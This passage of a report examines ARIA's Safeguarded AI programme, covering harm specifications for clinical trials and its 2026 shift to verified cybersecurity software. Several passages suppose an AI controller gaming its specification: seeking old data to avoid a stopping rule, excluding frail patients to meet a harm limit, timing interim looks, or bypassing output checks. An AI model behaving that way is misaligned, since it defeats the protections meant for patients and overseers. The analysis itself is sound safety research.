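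The two senses overlap, because the parties in a trial also exchange messages. Clinics report side effects, a laboratory returns blood results and a safety committee decides whether the next group may get a higher dose. One rule might be that no clinic receives permission to raise the dose until the committee has every report of serious side effects at the current dose. A checker could prove that no possible order of messages breaks this rule. With probabilities added, it could also calculate how often a report would arrive more than a day late. Lindus Health's announcement mentions only mathematical proofs, so it is unclear whether the pilot uses session types.

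Someone first has to turn the trial's protocol into a form that software can read. Most protocols are free text, with many conditions that depend on dates and on each other. ICH's *Interventional Clinical Trial Protocol Template* (2025) should help by giving each part of a protocol a standard place, although the wording within each part can still be ambiguous. ICH is the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, and its template came into effect in the European Union in June 2026.

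Suppose a protocol excludes anyone with "a serious infection in the last 30 days". A woman recovers from an infection, signs the consent form 20 days later and is due her first dose 15 days after that. She is excluded if the 30 days are counted back from the day she signs, but can take part if they are counted back from her first dose. A programmer could write either rule, and a verifier would confirm that the software follows the chosen rule.

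*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) studies this problem with published eligibility criteria. Two AI agents independently read the same criteria and formalised them in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, so that the researchers could measure how far the readings agreed. The paper warns that a formalisation can pass verification without being grounded in the original text, and that a real matching tool could then misclassify patients. Comparing the two readings reveals ambiguity where they disagree, but it won't find a mistake that both agents make.

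### A bound without a model of the body

The most familiar limit in trials is on the false-positive rate, the probability of concluding that a useless drug works. ICH's 1998 statistical guideline gives 5% as the conventional maximum. The 5% usually covers errors in both directions, which leaves 2.5% for wrongly finding the drug better than its comparator. The guideline also gives 10% to 20% as the conventional probability of missing a real effect of the size the trial was designed to detect.

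Both limits fit the template that Dalrymple expected most certificates to follow. For the false-positive rate, condition $A$ is "the drug has no effect", $B$ is "the trial finds that it works", and the upper limit $u$ is 0.025. For missed benefits, $A$ is "the drug has the planned effect", and the lower limit $l$ on the probability of $B$ is between 0.8 and 0.9.

The false-positive bound is remarkable because nobody needs to understand the drug to prove it. Take ten patients, of whom a computer picks five at random to receive the drug. All five recover and none of the others do. If the drug had no effect on anyone, the same five people would have recovered anyway, and the computer happened to pick exactly those five. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, so the probability of this is

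$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{1}{252}\approx 0.004.$$

The calculation depends only on the random draw, and the researchers know the draw's probabilities exactly because they create the randomness themselves. A proof about a power grid, by contrast, has to rely on a model of the whole network, which may be wrong.

*StatClaim* (2026) describes software that turns claims about a study's statistics into statements for Lean, a proof checker. This is close to the kind of certificate ARIA had in mind, but the software covers only selected statistical procedures. Some methods list every possible result, which limits the size of study they can handle. Two groups of 100 patients can produce 10,201 pairs of recovery totals, and every interim check adds more combinations. *StatClaim* also notes that its proofs depend on its definitions correctly representing the intended procedure.

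Even a strong proof limits only the risk of a mistaken conclusion, so a trial could have a false-positive rate of exactly 2.5% and still injure half of its participants.

### Raising the dose and stopping the trial

In an early cancer trial, doctors usually start with a low dose and raise it for later patients. In 1998, the statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed capping the probability that each new patient receives an overdose, given everything observed so far. An overdose here means a dose at which the rate of serious toxicity is above an acceptable level, often about a third of patients. A common cap on the probability is 25%.

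A stopping rule applies the same kind of calculation to the trial as a whole. Let $r$ be the unknown rate of serious toxicity. Before the trial, a uniform prior treats every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $x$ of $n$ patients have suffered serious toxicity, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.33 is

$$P(r>0.33\mid x,n)=\frac{\int_{0.33}^{1} r^{x}(1-r)^{n-x}\,dr}{\int_{0}^{1} r^{x}(1-r)^{n-x}\,dr}.$$

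| Serious toxicity among the first 10 patients | Probability that the true rate exceeds 0.33 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.96 |

If the rule is to stop when this probability reaches 0.8, the trial stops after five cases in ten patients but continues after four. Under a 25% cap on overdosing, applied to each dose separately, doctors could keep using this dose after two cases but not after three. Statisticians usually fit a curve across all the doses instead, so results at one dose also affect their estimates for the others.

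The prior matters a lot with so few patients. If the statisticians include an earlier trial at the same dose that had two cases in ten patients, they now have seven cases in twenty, the probability falls to 0.61, and the trial continues. So whoever decides whether the earlier patients were similar enough to include also decides whether the trial stops. A controller that had to meet the 0.8 rule could exploit this by looking for old data that lowers the probability.

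The two thresholds also include a judgement about costs. Let $c_s$ be the cost of stopping a trial whose toxicity is acceptable, and $c_t$ the cost of continuing one whose toxicity isn't. If $P$ is the probability that the toxicity is too high, stopping has the lower expected cost when

$$P>\frac{c_s}{c_s+c_t}.$$

A threshold of 0.8 therefore implies that stopping a good trial is four times as bad as continuing a harmful one. For the dose, the 25% cap implies that an overdose is three times as bad as withholding an acceptable dose. The difference makes some sense, because doctors can raise a low dose later, while stopping a trial may mean that nobody ever gets the drug. Statisticians often choose such thresholds by simulating how the trial would perform, without stating how bad they consider each error.

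### Standard care and consent

None of this resembles Dalrymple's limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms anyone who would otherwise be safe. In most trials for serious illnesses, the natural baseline is standard care rather than "doing nothing", because standard care is what patients outside the trial get, and often what the control group gets too.

Even with that change, the formula would rule out nearly every cancer trial. Suppose standard care causes serious toxicity in 20% of patients and the new drug does so in 21%. At least one patient in a hundred then suffers toxicity that standard care would have spared them. If only ten people take the drug, and their risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them is harmed in this way is

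$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096,$$

which is almost a thousand times the limit. Trials avoid the problem by limiting how frequent the harm may be, or how likely the researchers are to be wrong about its frequency. They do not promise that nobody will be harmed.

People accept this partly because participants have read about the risks and signed a consent form, whereas a household that loses power because of a grid controller never agreed to the experiment. Dalrymple's formula has no term for consent. A team could add one by redefining the harm predicate to count only harms the participant had not accepted, but a sponsor could then make nearly any trial pass by listing every conceivable side effect on the form.

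It would be safer to keep counting every serious injury and let consent affect only the threshold. The threshold would have to depend on the information participants had, and each participant's consent would cover only that participant. Someone who agreed to a 10% risk of serious toxicity has not agreed to the risk suggested by five cases in ten patients, so the researchers would have to ask for consent again.

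The acceptable toxicity rate also depends on the disease. A rate of one third may be tolerable for people with advanced cancer and no other treatment, but it would be clearly unacceptable in a vaccine trial with healthy volunteers. The 0.33 limit therefore reflects a judgement about what patients stand to gain as well as how much harm is acceptable.

### Excluded patients and the burden of taking part

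By one estimate, trials typically exclude more than 75% of patients, although doctors often prescribe the treatments much more widely afterwards. Suppose a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and a trial excludes people whose kidneys work poorly. Five per cent of the participants suffer serious toxicity. In the excluded group the rate would have been 30%. If a fifth of the patients who later take the drug belong to that group, the overall rate is

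$$0.8\times 5\%+0.2\times 30\%=10\%,$$

twice what the trial found. A limit on harm to participants gives the AI a reason to design such a trial, because every frail person it excludes makes the limit easier to meet. Including them would expose them to the risk sooner, but in smaller numbers and under closer observation. A specification that included future patients could weigh one against the other, provided that somebody could estimate the 30% without having tested the drug on those patients.

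The burden on participants is easier to measure, but the usual limits leave it out. Participants travel to clinics, give blood, undergo scans and sometimes have biopsies that their own treatment doesn't require. One extra half-day visit for each of 400 participants takes up 200 days of their time. Fewer visits would reduce this burden, but doctors might discover side effects too late. An AI required only to limit toxicity could recommend weekly visits, and one required only to cut costs could recommend almost none.

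### Two harms to future patients

A trial can harm people who never took part in two ways. If it finds that a useless drug works, patients may suffer side effects for nothing or give up a better treatment. If it misses a real benefit, patients go without a drug that would have helped them. For a fixed number of participants, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

For a standard comparison of two averages, the probability of detecting a real effect is approximately

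$$\Phi(d-z_\alpha).$$

Here $d$ is the size of the effect divided by the standard error of the trial's estimate. A useless drug's test statistic would exceed the cut-off $z_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, the false-positive rate, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A trial with $d=2.8$ has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual $\alpha$ of 2.5%.

The table applies this trial to two invented diseases. Half of the drugs that reach the trial work. The first disease is fatal and has no treatment, so missing a good drug leads to 1,000 deaths and approving a useless one leads to 100. The second already has a good treatment, so missing a slightly better drug leads to only 20 deaths, while approving a useless one leads to 1,000 because patients switch to it.

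| False-positive rate | Chance of missing a drug that works | Expected deaths, first disease | Expected deaths, second disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 37 | 51 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 101 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 41% | 206 | 7 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 410 | 8 |

For the first disease, the most lenient false-positive rate in the table is the best, and Dalrymple's example threshold of one in 10,000 would cause about eleven times as many deaths. For the second, the best of the four rates is 0.5%. No single rate minimises harm for both diseases, so whoever sets the rate has to judge how much good the drug might do and how bad the alternatives are.

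Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found the same pattern in 2019, when they estimated the harm from both errors for real diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, their best false-positive rate was roughly 25%. For prostate cancer it was below the customary 2.5%. Regulators have good reasons not to adopt such figures directly. The estimates depend on uncertain guesses about untested drugs, and a regulator that approved many useless drugs might lose doctors' trust. A single conventional rate also makes it harder for sponsors to negotiate a looser standard. But the conventional rate also involves a judgement about benefit, which may not suit every disease it is applied to.

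Dalrymple's do-nothing comparison would settle the conflict in favour of inaction, which few patients would choose. If the AI had done nothing, there would have been no trial and no new drug, so patients who miss out on a good drug are no worse off. The formula counts only those whom a useless drug harms, so inaction again gets the best score. If the baseline is the trial that human researchers would have designed, the formula can count a missed benefit as harm, provided that their trial would have detected the benefit.

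A larger trial can reduce both errors. To lower the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 0.01% and keep an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need about 2.65 times as many participants, so a trial of 400 people would grow to about 1,060. This protects future patients, but about half of the additional 660 participants would receive a drug that might be toxic, and patients would wait longer for the drug if it works. Stopping early protects participants but can deprive future patients of a useful drug. If the true rate of serious toxicity is 20%, which might be acceptable, the rule above would still stop the trial after ten patients about 3% of the time.

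### Designing a trial and running one

In 2024 Dalrymple listed the "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials" among possible applications, which suggests an AI that changes a trial while it is running. The Lindus Health pilot is about planning trials, and both Ammann's thesis and ARIA's programme page now refer to "clinical trial design". Planning a trial and changing one that is running involve different harms, baselines and opportunities to prevent mistakes.

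ARIA's policy on clinical trials (2024) uses the World Health Organization's definition, under which a trial assigns people to health-related interventions to evaluate the effects. An AI that recommends a design has not yet assigned anyone to an intervention. If it does nothing, the researchers write the protocol themselves, so their design is the obvious baseline. An ethics committee and a regulator review the plan before the first patient receives a dose, which gives them time to catch errors. An error they miss can affect everyone in the trial and then every patient who gets the drug, and it may take years to discover.

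At the design stage, a team can also calculate how a safety rule will perform. For example, if a drug causes serious toxicity in half of all patients, the rule that stops the trial at five cases in ten patients has about a 38% chance of not stopping it at that check. A reviewer who thinks this is too high can ask for an earlier check or a lower threshold before any patient is treated.

An AI that controls a running trial might choose the next patient's dose, and a mistake could injure that patient within days. As on the grid, "doing nothing" is ambiguous, since it could mean continuing the last dose, even a toxic one, or stopping a treatment that helps. The dose the written protocol would have prescribed is a better baseline.

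The controller also has to act before it has all the evidence. If serious side effects take three weeks to appear and two patients join each week, six more people will have received the dose before doctors learn whether it harmed the first. At a toxicity rate of one half, three of those six would be expected to suffer serious harm. A specification for the controller would have to count patients whose results are still unknown, or require a pause between doses.

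Checking the results frequently also creates a statistical problem. If researchers test the data at five evenly spaced points and declare success the first time the result passes the usual 5% test, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter test at each check, after fixing in advance either the number of checks or the rate at which the trial may use up its allowance for false positives. A controller that could decide for itself when to look at the data or when to stop would need a proof that covers every such choice. Otherwise, it could meet the 5% limit at each check and still approve ineffective drugs more often than the limit allows.

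## November 2025 to December 2026: the turn to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the programme's direction while the pilots were still running. In November 2025 it was about to close applications for the £18 million machine-learning award, which would have paid a non-profit to develop AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, because he expected mainstream AI models to soon gain most of the necessary abilities. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and ARIA did. In ARIA's post about the decision, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected.

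In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million to the tooling area and gave a second reason for the change. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on this is less likely than before, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. If governments had required gatekeepers, every powerful AI would have needed a harm specification before it could act. Without that requirement, organisations write one only if they see a benefit in it.

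ARIA gave a related reason for redirecting the applications area. It had wanted the pilots to demonstrate a safer way of supplying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. A network company, for example, might receive a certified controller for its grid but no direct access to the model that designed it. Withholding such models would reduce the danger from them only if people couldn't easily get them elsewhere. ARIA had hypothesised that risky models might not become openly available, but it concluded that AI progress had disproved this.

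### The end of funding for physical domains

In the same notice, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the pilots, on which it had planned to spend about £8 million. Existing projects could continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few unnamed teams. In early December 2026, the only open call on ARIA's funding page for the programme was for cybersecurity. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether another applications call will follow in 2027.

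Rapid progress in AI is a good reason not to pay for specialised models that companies may soon offer anyway, but a weaker reason to stop work on harm in power grids, because operators will be more tempted to hand AI control as it improves. Dalrymple's other argument, that feedback comes much faster in information technology, is stronger. A team of attackers can test a program in a week, whereas testing a grid controller to the standard of Dalrymple's example would take decades.

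### Properties of a program

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter or leave a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall's basic security property could be written as

$$\forall h\;\forall m:\quad \text{Forwards}(h,m)\Rightarrow\text{Allowed}(h,m).$$

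Here $m$ is any message, $h$ is the history of earlier messages, and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The formula means that the firewall forwards a message only if its filtering rules allow it, whatever has arrived before. Unlike Dalrymple's 2024 harm formula, it has no set of victims, no comparison with doing nothing and no threshold. A proof has to cover every possible message, but it doesn't need a wind forecast or a model of how a household copes without electricity.

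Memory safety, another property of this kind, requires that a program never read or write memory outside the areas set aside for it. The Heartbleed bug, which ARIA mentions in its cybersecurity call of May 2026, broke this rule in widely used encryption software. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever the server had stored next to it. A memory-safety proof rules out such a reply whether the neighbouring memory contains a password or nothing of value, so nobody has to estimate the damage a leak would do.

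The proof still depends on a model of the machine. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, can introduce bugs. Processor manufacturers often describe those instructions only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and two chips may implement the same document differently. But engineers designed these machines and can test them, so making the model match reality should be easier than for a power grid that is supplying customers.

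ARIA left verified software out of its 2024 call because researchers already regarded it as possible. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, had produced flight software for a helicopter that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. By 2026 ARIA wanted to know whether AI could reduce the labour of verification enough to make it practical for everyday software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took people about 27 person-years. At that rate, a firewall of 50,000 lines would take about 145 person-years.

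AI has already made parts of this faster. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. However, each task came with its specification, so these scores don't show whether a model can decide what a program should do.

A specification may be correct as far as it goes and still be too weak. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications to the call, Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that

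$$\forall x:\quad \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x,$$

so every file survives compression unchanged. A program that left all files as they were would also satisfy this equation, without saving any space. In the same way, a firewall that blocked every message would satisfy the property above and cut the water company off from its own pumps. The harm formula of 2024 has the same weakness.

### What a secure program can still allow

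ARIA limited the call to "pure cyber", its term for attacks that consist of sending bits to code running on hardware. It reasons that a team can, in principle, completely describe the limits on how such code can behave. If a proof shows that the program always stays within those limits, an attacker has no flaw to exploit. The definition excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with software before delivery or measure physical signals such as a chip's power use.

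ARIA estimates that pure cyber makes up 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and the excluded attacks make up the rest. Even perfect software everywhere would therefore leave 60 to 70% of today's losses, and probably more, because some attackers would switch to tricking employees. ARIA responds that defenders could then concentrate on the other routes.

The call gives six examples of suitable targets. None of their specifications contains a probability or mentions a person who might be hurt. The table shows four of the specifications, each with an invented example of harm it would permit.

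| Target | Property to prove | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Server for remote logins | no session opens without a valid login | a thief logs in with a stolen key and stops a pump |
| Software that manages a private network | only authorised devices can reach each resource | the company has authorised the wrong device |
| Output path of an AI system | every output passes through all the required checks | a check approves a dangerous instruction |
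| Runtime for AI agents | an agent can use only the tools it has permission for | the agent misuses a permitted tool |

ARIA describes the guarantee in the third row as structural, because it covers whether each check takes place but not whether it gives the right answer. This is useful because a good check doesn't help if the AI can bypass it. But if the AI controls a grid and the check has to decide whether a command would harm anyone, the team writing it faces the same problem as the electricity pilots.

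For some of these targets, much of the specification is already written. The protocols for secure logins and encrypted web traffic have published standards, and the proof has to show that the program follows them. For other targets, ARIA offers teams access to operators of critical infrastructure, who can say which properties matter in practice. ARIA requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them, whereas the pilots could keep their specifications confidential.

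ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, and it tries to catch omissions by having a separate team attack the finished software. In each eight-week cycle, builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. A grid team could adopt this method by paying people to look for ways to hurt customers without breaking any limit in the specification.

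The call offered £20 million, whereas ARIA had planned £13.4 million for both phases of its work on physical domains. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. By late November 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a further round with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. There appears to be no public announcement of awards from that round.

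### What survived from the first thesis

Ammann still wants a specification language that can express an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing and, as Dalrymple also wanted, cover uncertainty without probabilities. Some of the theory work therefore serves the original kind of harm specification more than the new cybersecurity targets. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. They include one on the theory of specification languages and another on certificates for claims about how a system behaves over time.

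Grids, supply chains and clinical trials also remain among Ammann's examples. She expects the programme to move through more complicated software and hardware first, then reach such domains as its tools mature. Some systems might only advise people, and their recommendations would come with a certificate that they meet a specification within the model. Others might act on their own, with a monitor and a backup controller in case the main controller fails.

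Ammann sets a different goal for scientific modelling, in which she includes the optimisation of clinical trials. She wants models that people can audit and use in important decisions, rather than AI certified to act alone. She suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness because the underlying causes are uncertain. That would protect patients much less, since a model of a drug could be consistent with every completed trial and still underestimate the drug's toxicity in patients whom those trials excluded.

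Ammann also asks how one organisation can rely on another's proof, a problem the 2024 thesis hardly touched. A regulator would need good reason to believe that a certificate applies to the controller on the grid and not an earlier version, but the network company may not want to hand over a detailed map of its lines. The company could keep the map secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It would still have to disclose the specification, because otherwise the regulator couldn't tell which harms the certificate covered.

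### Tools for auditing a specification

Once AI can write programs and prove things about them, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The interaction area, which HASH leads, is meant to supply the tools for this. Some would help experts translate between informal aims and formal statements. Others would look for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, or record who made each change and why. Ammann also wants tools that monitor a system while it runs.

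An auditing tool for the grid might search for days when the frequency stays within its limit but harm still occurs. Unless its model included trains, the tool would miss that they can stop before any home loses power, so someone would first have to ask the manufacturer how the trains' electronics respond. Ammann's plan includes tools for drawing out this kind of knowledge, which is spread across several parties.

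Her thesis cites *Intent Formalization* (2026), a survey of this problem by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, because there is nothing else to compare it with. His simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One programmer would keep a single 2, while another would delete both. Each could prove their program correct under their own reading of the request.

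He proposes two tests for a specification, using examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It is sound on those examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. To measure completeness, a tool alters the outputs so that they become wrong and calculates

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{altered outputs that the specification rejects}}{\text{all altered outputs}}.$$

Suppose a program should find the numbers that two lists share. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. A specification might require every number in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats. It rejects the wrong answer "2, 5" but accepts two other wrong answers, "2" and an empty answer, so it scores one third on these three alterations. Also requiring every shared number to appear in the answer raises the score to 1.

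Expert reviewers had rated a specification with this gap as "strong". Lahiri's automated method found the fault. It also found two specifications that were inconsistent because of copying errors and three that people had labelled wrongly, possibly including this one. This is good evidence that an expert's approval isn't enough, even for a specification of two lines. Harm specifications would be far longer, and their reviewers would have to think about hospitals and weather as well as logic.

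Other results in the survey are encouraging, though most come from Lahiri's own research group and concern small programming problems. In one study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time with TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a 2024 study, language models wrote conditions that programs' outputs should meet, and these conditions caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. Newer models may catch more.

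TiCoder's approach could help people compare harm specifications without reading formulas. Using a tool based on it, a householder could read about the evening when an AI disconnects 400 of 1,000 homes, and about what would have happened without the AI, then say whether the AI had done harm. Her answer would favour either the do-nothing baseline or a comparison with today's operator, although other people might answer differently.

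Researchers can also test a specification against known failures. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which draws on a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in 2026 on the messaging service Signal. An AI system helped prove security properties for parts of the protocol and found no new faults there. When the researchers applied it to older versions with known faults, it identified the faults and the proof failed. If the proof had succeeded, the specification would have been missing something.

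Grid engineers could do the same with past blackouts, and drug companies with past shortages, by running each event through the model and checking whether the specification counts it as harm. A limit on frequency would catch the outage of August 2019 but miss a local power cut. The test can cover only recorded harms, though, and Ofgem's interruption statistics leave out injuries. Lahiri's methods also assume that users know what they want from their own programs. The user of a grid controller is the network company, so auditors would have to ask ventilator patients and other customers the same questions to learn which outcomes they regard as harm.
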